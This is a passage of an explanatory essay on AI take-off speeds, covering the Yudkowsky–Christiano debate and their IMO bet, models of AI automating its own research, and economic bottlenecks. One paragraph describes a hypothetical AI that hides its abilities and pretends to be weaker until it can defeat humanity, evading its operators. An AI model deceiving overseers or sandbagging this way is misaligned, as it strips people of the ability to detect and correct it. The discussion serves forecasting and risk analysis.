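They also disagreed about how a general ability would first appear. If generality is as valuable as Yudkowsky believed, Christiano expected developers to accept higher costs and slower systems to get it as early as they could. The first general systems would then be poor at most things and improve from there. Yudkowsky found this plausible but thought it fell far short of a gradual take-off. A newly general AI might already write code and do arithmetic far better than our ancestors could when they became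 general thinkers, and its makers could give it a hundred times more computing power. He asked what sort of AI would be general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to lead to something much stronger in that time. Christiano's post doesn't describe such a system in detail.

Part of this dispute is about which measure of progress to look at. Matthew Barnett pointed out in the comments on Alexander's post that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts English text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that people can't tell from the test score which abilities will come with it. On one version of the scale, where lower is better, a model that scores 0.95 is a toy, one that scores 0.90 is largely useless, and one that scores 0.80 is useful. Nobody could have predicted from the graph that models would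 become useful at that score.

Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, its makers publish a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate, society changes completely. Yudkowsky concludes that smooth trends are nearly useless as a warning, since people don't know where on a trend line the important abilities lie.

Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and its test scores, and he invited Yudkowsky to name a better measure. The challenge is fair for farms, factories and hospitals, where output is easy enough to count. It works less well for the ability that worries Yudkowsky most, an AI's capacity to defeat humanity, because that isn't sold in units that can be counted.

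### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

Yudkowsky also expects a threshold in AI's ability to improve itself, which he compares to the one in a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A 0.2% increase in this factor can turn a reaction that dies out into one that explodes. With a factor of 0.999, a million neutrons fall to about 45 after 10,000 generations, while with a factor of 1.001 they grow to about 22 billion.

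On this analogy, an AI just below the threshold would find a few improvements to itself and then stop, while a slightly better one would keep finding them. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the interval might be a month, or even an hour. People went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building simple AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time in evolution.

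Alexander found the reactor a confusing comparison, because an AI doesn't lose its past improvements the way a reactor loses neutrons. He imagined that Elon Musk replaced his brain with a computer of equal ability, became immortal and spent his time studying his own algorithms. If Musk needs a year to raise his IQ by one point, the next point might take longer, because he has already made the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. An intelligence explosion requires the gain in intelligence to outweigh the growing difficulty, and researchers use formal models of returns to research to estimate whether it would.

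The argument for an explosion is partly about speed. In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky imagined minds that run a million times faster than ours and could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He asked whether such minds would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. That seems unlikely, although they would have to wait for factories and experiments, which Alexander notes would come to limit the pace of progress.

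Christiano agrees that AI will speed up AI research a great deal. He expects people and AI together to eventually make progress twice as fast as people alone. The speed might double again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would occur within a year of the first. In practice, something would prevent this.

He argued that if some AI could go from modest to overwhelming in a day, then years earlier there would have been an AI that could do it in a month, and the earlier AI would have become overwhelming first.

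Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the "speed" of a whole research field, and asked whether slow journal editors would count as part of it. Christiano said they would, to the extent that they held things up. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky has to assume that AI will help researchers a little, then improve for a long time without helping any more, and then suddenly do everything. He finds this unconvincing because research can be partly handed over, as in some laboratories where interns do most of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems. The rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026 fits the gradual view of this stage, since programmers started handing over much of their work before AI could do all of it, but it doesn't rule out a later threshold.

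### Hardware waiting for software

The threshold argument is stronger if there is a *hardware overhang*, meaning that a large stock of computing power is ready for the first system that can use it well. Yudkowsky described a team that puts together the parts of a general mind. People can't enlarge their brains a hundredfold, but the team could run a system a hundred times larger on a hundred times as many chips, and some of its thoughts might run 10,000 times faster. The system would have far more brainpower than went into designing it, and could use that to design a better successor.

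Christiano thinks companies would have closed most of this gap already. He argues that once AI is obviously profitable, the leading firms will spend nearly all they can on it, so no one will be able to increase the computing power of the best system a hundredfold overnight. He thinks someone will always have trained a somewhat smaller system a little earlier. He told Yudkowsky that he expected competition for chips to push up prices and chip factories to expand to meet demand.

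Yudkowsky imagined a different sequence, in which a laboratory gets one exciting result and its board then decides to put $100 million into a larger version. A slightly worse system had come earlier, but it excited nobody and so attracted no money. The size of the overhang therefore depends on how much firms are already spending when the important result arrives. A company that already uses most of its chips for its largest system has few left to produce a sudden jump, though a cleverer way of using the same chips could still produce one.

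### Growth that looks ordinary until the end

Yudkowsky thinks the gradual view has a problem even if AI itself improves smoothly, because governments and large organisations block most of the ways a moderately clever AI could raise output. He said that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but that getting permission to sell it takes years. He also said that regulation accounts for most of the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology, and that local rules stop people from building houses however good the builder is. He suggested that a company able to build a world-ending AI could use the same methods to build a true self-driving car, but that regulators would approve the car a few years after the world had ended.

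He also expects deception to hide the warning signs. An AI that can conceal only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can conceal everything, since its operators might otherwise catch it. In Alexander's example, an AI with an IQ of 200 calculates that it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, so it pretends to be less able than it is until it gets there. Economic growth would look normal or even disappointing in the meantime.

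Christiano doubted that every country would hold AI back so thoroughly. When Yudkowsky asked where there was room for a general revolution, Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and added that "factories" was one word for a thousand different things. He thought some governments might refuse to build them, but probably not all. He also argued in his 2018 post that powerful AI would be quicker to put to use than the AI of that year, and that systems in between would take an intermediate amount of time.

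He conceded that a hard take-off becomes very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, and then one day start doing so. Rules and habits that delay AI would then make the eventual change more sudden.

The two arguments don't apply equally well to the three sectors in the composite. Yudkowsky's description fits medicine well, because testing a treatment and getting it approved take years. Christiano's fits manufacturing better, because a firm can reorganise a production line without a regulator's approval for each improvement. So even if Yudkowsky is right about medicine, a long period of useful but imperfect AI should have some detectable effect on manufacturing.

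### Probabilities and a bet

Neither man is certain that the other is wrong. Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance to a fast take-off by his own definition, according to Astral Codex Ten, and 10–20% to the more extreme kind Yudkowsky describes. Yudkowsky called it "massively overdetermined" that world output would not double over four years before the end. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's slow take-off a 69% chance, about four points lower than before the 2021 debate. In a small survey of readers, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky).

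Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, since both expected fairly normal growth for some time and the evidence Yudkowsky would consider decisive would come only with the catastrophe. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, and said that such growth, if clearly due to AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. Christiano expected income from Codex to start below $10 million a year and then double annually, while Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two years.

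They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano wrote that a gold might raise his probability of a hard take-off from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended less on the slow, smooth growth of machine learning than he had thought.

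Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the result for the prediction market on the question. OpenAI's model was general-purpose and had no training designed for the contest, according to the company's statements in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

The result is good evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but weak evidence about take-off. He had warned that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on automatic theorem proving. One commenter, who took Yudkowsky's side for different reasons, guessed that most deep learning specialists would have put the odds above 16%, and they could have done so without believing in sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *We didn’t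 learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the AI solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. On that reading, the medal came from steady progress that was faster than Christiano expected.

Christiano had proposed giving Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit for a win, because Yudkowsky had assigned the event twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano added that it would also be reasonable to change one's mind much less, because neither had thought very carefully about the question.

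### What they agree on, and the composite scene

Both men expect extremely rapid change once AI is better than people at research. Similarly, in Tom Davidson's model of smooth progress, significantly superhuman AI arrives within a year of AI that can do every human job, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

The two views differ over how much the world changes before that moment, and so how much warning people would get. In a sudden jump, a single laboratory might control the outcome, and its safety methods would have to work the first time. A gradual take-off would leave more time for tests, but it isn't necessarily safer, because many companies and countries would be competing throughout, and the situation could change too quickly for anyone to carry out a long-term plan.

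The gradual view also requires enough time for a four-year doubling. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date, there isn't much time for one unless the rest of the economy takes several more years to respond. Christiano said in 2021 that he wouldn't have much confidence in his forecast if the most extreme changes came as early as 2025.

Hanson's view supports only one of the composite's four claims, breadth, and he expects the broad gains to take decades. Yudkowsky's view supports speed, discontinuity and breadth, since he expects one general ability to extend to almost every kind of work. It gives little support to the short lag, because he expects regulators and cautious organisations to hold back useful products until an AI no longer needs their permission. He thinks such an AI would probably kill everyone before it improved farming.

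Christiano's view supports fast, broad gains and a lag that shortens as the systems improve, but not the sudden jump. He would object most to the end of the scene, where nobody had seen such gains a year earlier. If he is right, before any company releases the decisive system, weaker systems will have brought large gains in ordinary sectors, especially in factories, and world output will probably have doubled over a four-year period.

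## Models of AI speeding up its own research

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The economist Charles Jones put that difficulty into an equation in 1995 to explain economic growth, and several groups have recently applied the equation to AI and tried to estimate its parameters.

### From better software to more researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop. AI systems take over more of the work of AI research and development (R&D), which has the same effect as hiring a larger and faster workforce. That workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software,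 meaning algorithms, code and training data, because developers can use better software almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A *software intelligence explosion* is one that would happen even if the number of chips stayed the same.

By one estimate, AI could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies employ thousands. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In tests built from AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and dividing the daily total by that number gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. In addition, 20 million researchers sharing one company's chips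 would often repeat each other's work or wait for a chance to test an idea.

### Returns to research

Research gets harder as a field uses up its easy ideas. In computer chips, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. *Returns to research*, written r, measures how quickly this happens in AI software. It is the number of times software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

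Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to software efficiency. Progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

If r is 1.2, doubling efficiency once takes 1/1.2, or about 0.83, doublings of cumulative research. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^0.83, or about 1.78, times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do this work, so it takes about 89% as long (1.78/2). If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2^1.25, or about 2.38, times as much work, so it takes about 19% longer (2.38/2). If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before.

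These differences add up. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months as the time that software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of training. Starting from there, the doublings would take this many months:

| r | 1st doubling | 5th | 10th | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 111 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 1.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 28 |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. That can't happen, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Even if r is below 1, as in the top row, millions of AI researchers might raise the pace a great deal when they first arrived, though it would then decline.

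Chan and colleagues write the same idea as the equation dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much progress extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate increases with A if r, which equals λ/β, is greater than 1. In the worked example above, λ is 1.

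### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. If both triple every year, r is 1. Researchers measure efficiency by how much less computing power an AI needs each year to reach a fixed score. Effort is harder to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured it by counting the people who had published papers in each of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

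*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compared these with other estimates. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden took their value from computer vision (programs that interpret images) in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Ege Erdil and two colleagues used computer chess. Tadepalli's own estimate divides recent growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by growth in AI companies' staff, about 2.4-fold a year.

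| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and it comes from the most relevant field. It may be too high, because computing power grew rapidly in the same years and some of the gains credited to better software would have been impossible without it. The transformer, for instance, helps far more in large training runs than in small ones. Other errors make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they count a smarter AI as merely equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. Nearly all of them also measure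 how efficiently models are trained, although the number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on how efficiently models run.

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast an explosion might be. The averages for the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, about 17 months from full automation, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation holds r constant and ignores any shortage of computing power or data.

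The 17-month estimate also depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. But researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some effort, and Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. With λ set to 1 and the same r, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months. With r at 1.2, it takes about three years, and software would have to become roughly a million times more efficient in that time. The computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. So the 17-month estimate assumes that r holds steady over about as much progress as the field made in those seven years, and the three-year estimate assumes that it holds steady over much more.

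### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI spent on R&D in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products. If the number of chips stayed fixed, extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Davidson, who thinks an explosion plausible, set out this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He used a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, in this case research labour and computing power. With one setting for how strongly they depend on each other, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30 times, which is still about three times the pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation. The speed-up would be temporary because ideas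 would keep getting harder to find after adding researchers had stopped helping.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed by many orders of magnitude, so if the formula were right, one of the two would be a hard limit by now, and neither is. Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple formula. He thought it was weaker against a version in which the scarce input is experiments almost as large as the best models, since a fixed stock of chips can run only a few of those.

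The size of the experiments is therefore crucial. If they have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R and D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* replies that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so AI could keep speeding them up. This helps less if companies respond by training larger models, which then need larger experiments. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from small tests, and AI might get better at this. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

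### Tasks that AI can't do, and efficiency without capability

Some parts of research may resist automation. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and extra work on other tasks couldn't make up for this, research output could rise at most tenfold, however many AI systems did the rest. Tadepalli assumes researchers can partly work around such tasks, and his baseline figure gives a limit of about 370-fold. Under either assumption, progress eventually stalls unless the share of work left to people keeps shrinking.

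He therefore separates two kinds of improvement that a single r combines. *Efficiency* is how much work a chip gets done on tasks that AI can already do, and *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model, an explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do hold up the research. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

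To estimate capability, Tadepalli started from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to software and estimated, from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. His central values are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%.

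Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. The draws cover the published evidence, which is thin, and his model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments. The capability figure also rests on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. That may be reasonable for programming, but choosing which idea to pursue can be hard even if it takes only an afternoon. His firmest result is that better data on efficiency would reduce the model's uncertainty most, since that one number accounts for 45% of it.

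### Time to train the next model

Large training runs can take three months or more, and a better design is of little use until a model has been trained with it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time taken by one cycle of improvement the *generation time*. Equations like Jones's leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord shows that if every cycle takes at least some minimum time, AI can't improve infinitely within a finite period, however large the improvement in each cycle. Progress can still accelerate as long as the cycles keep getting shorter. He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up to a much faster but steady rate and later level off.

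At the tenfold pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. If training still took three months, each new model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before it.

Developers can get around this by improving a finished model several times without retraining it from scratch, or by training more efficiently to reach the same ability sooner. Ord notes that some loops are already very short, since an AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects these gains to run out quickly if the model doesn't change. There is no direct evidence of how far companies can shorten the longer loops.

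### How much research AI does already

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The rates vary widely by type of work. The table adds two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the same results.

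| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Automating only the top two rows would save a company's researchers a lot of watching and answering, but they would still have to build most of the next model themselves. The summary also repeats OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. The rise understates the improvement if staff now give agents harder work, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks to avoid.

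People still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of OpenAI's 2026 models. But some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning, according to OpenAI's September report.

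Researchers value the help. By October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers gave median answers of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Anthropic measures the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

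None of these figures shows whether the loop can sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out a test using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set r at 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For progress to accelerate without more chips or people, those points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

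Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model of 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. Passing the test would have required at least a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably well short of sustaining itself over that period. But 9% is an average, and they think each point has been adding more than the one before it.

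AI progress also appears to have sped up only modestly, if at all. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, while Epoch AI put the general trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and growth in computing power contributed to both.

### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. This fits Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

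Cunningham and colleagues cite Clark's forecast alongside more cautious ones that METR collected in August 2025. METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) how likely it was that effective compute, computing power adjusted for better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They answered before coding agents spread quickly in early 2026, and might give higher odds today.

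*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forecasts of human-level AI in general early in 2026. Prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI within one to four years. Chan and colleagues think AI may well automate its own research before most other work, so an intelligence explosion could begin before any of these dates.

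The wording of a survey question alone can change the answer by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a large 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. In a survey one year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Opinion was changing so fast that the 2023 answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

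### Better software and better harvests

A software explosion could happen without a comparable jump in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep speeding up its own research. AI improves fastest where it can easily check its own answers, as in programming and mathematics. It can test a new algorithm by running and timing it, but to test a new cattle feed it has to wait for the cattle to grow. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at work whose results can't be clearly scored.

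The gains could still spread, because a system that improves its own algorithms might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. Chan and colleagues say that even then, experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep superhuman AI from speeding up other technologies very much. Making software 500 times more efficient reduces the computing power needed to give a farmer the same planting advice, but doesn't by itself raise crop yields.

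## What limits turning intelligence into food, goods and cures

Good planting advice doesn't raise a harvest until a farmer has bought the seed, planted it and waited for the crop to grow. Making any physical product with AI involves steps like these, and AI speeds up some of them far more than others. A *bottleneck* is a step that AI doesn't speed up and that therefore limits the pace of the whole process. Nearly all writers on the subject accept that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how long these will last.

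### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose a firm takes 100 days to develop a product, and AI makes 90 days of that work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other ten stay the same, so the job now takes 10.9 days, about nine times faster than before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would still take ten days, so it could never be more than ten times faster.

If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Suppose a job takes a firm 100 days, and AI does 90 days of that work 100 times faster. The job then takes 10.9 days, a gain of 9.2 times. An AI that makes 99% of the work only ten times faster gives the same gain, so the share of the work that AI speeds up often matters more than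 how much faster it makes that share. In the first case, an even faster AI could not raise the gain above 10 times, but halving the ten slow days would raise it to 17.

The AI Futures Project allowed for this even in the software part of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, by September 2027, 300,000 copies of OpenBrain's best system each think about 50 times as fast as a person, equivalent to some 15 million researchers. They speed up progress in algorithms only about 50-fold, because they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

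The formula assumes that steps happen one after another and that the amount of slow work is fixed, but neither is always true. A builder can order steel while the architect is still drawing the roof. Better planning can also remove slow steps. If a chemist would normally test ten catalysts in a row, at six weeks each, and AI chooses so well that three tests are enough, testing takes 18 weeks instead of 60.

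### Weak links

Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all necessary. (Charles Jones also wrote the 1995 equation behind the models of an intelligence explosion.) Total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, or "weak links", and total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task. For example, extra tractors don't make up for a lack of seed. If σ is above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and people can get round a slow task by using more of a fast one, as when email made slow post matter much less.

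The table shows what the formula gives for ten equally important tasks if AI multiplies the output of some of them by 100 and no worker changes jobs.

| How the tasks combine | AI improves one task | AI improves nine tasks | Nine tasks, unlimited improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.1 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| Borderline (σ = 1) | 1.6 times | 63 times | No limit |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 3.6 times | 83 times | No limit |

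The top row gives the same 9.2 as the product that took 100 days, because at σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4–0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, which isn't quite the same as substitution between tasks. With weak links, an unlimited supply of one thing raises total output only by about its share of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would make the country roughly 2% richer. AI optimists can reply that AI will go beyond that 2% by taking over tasks that people do now.

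Jones and Tonetti also explain why automation usually raises output slowly. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it gains nothing on the day it switches. The gains come later because machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have, a gap that adds up to about a third after ten years. This explanation assumes that machines catch up with people gradually. If customers received several generations of AI together, as Davidson thought possible, the machines could already be cheaper than workers when firms switched, and firms could gain immediately.

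In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. These numbers are preliminary. To find out which tasks firms had automated in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic".

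Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks most of the disagreement between the two groups comes from weak links. The speed of automation matters too. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly from a belief that AI will automate work sooner than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a research review, describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. So even economists who accept weak links can expect explosive growth if they also expect AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly.

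Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its risks forward, because someone who wants to do damage has to break only one link. For example, a hacker with a superhuman programming system could attack banks long before the same system made anyone much richer.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei approaches the problem one field at a time. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he suggests asking in the same way how much a given task would gain from more intelligence. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". He lists five things that can keep them low:

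- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells divide at a fixed rate, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but their accelerators produce too little data to choose between them.
- Some things are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People set limits through laws, habits and fears. He thinks this is why nuclear power and supersonic flight have had less effect than they might have.
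- Physical laws set limits that nobody can remove, such as the minimum energy needed for a computation.

Most of these limits can loosen with time. AI might help scientists design laboratory tests to replace some animal experiments, build a bigger accelerator or improve the rules for clinical trials. Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and less as it finds ways around them. In the economists' terms, tasks that are complements now may become substitutes in ten years.

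His best-known forecast is that powerful AI will bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. That period begins once there are millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory work as well as analyse data. He argues that major discoveries, which come about once a year and are often new tools such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive more than half of progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

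This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from successes, and almost any discovery looks overdue in hindsight. The forecast also fits 50 years of progress into 5, a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, if the steps stay the same, that is possible only if no more than a tenth of the time biological research takes today cannot be shortened. If growing cells, raising animals and following patients take up more than that, AI has to eliminate some of these steps or run many of them in parallel.

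Amodei relies partly on running work in parallel, since he thinks many discoveries don't depend on one another. He is even open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both would require a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. A single year leaves too little time for experiments that must be done in sequence, however many laboratories are at work. This is a serious problem for the composite scene, which allows eight months between the release of the AI and the cancer cures.

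### Robots that build robots

The strongest argument that AI will overcome physical limits is that it could produce its own workforce. Today, a country that doubled its factories would soon run out of people to staff them. If robots could do the work, factories could make robots that build more factories, and physical output could grow without more people. Writers call this an *industrial explosion*.

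*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over. In this estimate, individual workers would produce twice as much, better-run organisations would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work. These figures are guesses, and the total makes little allowance for shortages of power or machinery.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the later stage. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI which can do any remote job could also control a robot. On that assumption, a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it replaced only one worker's 40-hour week, it would take about 25 weeks, still very quick for a machine.

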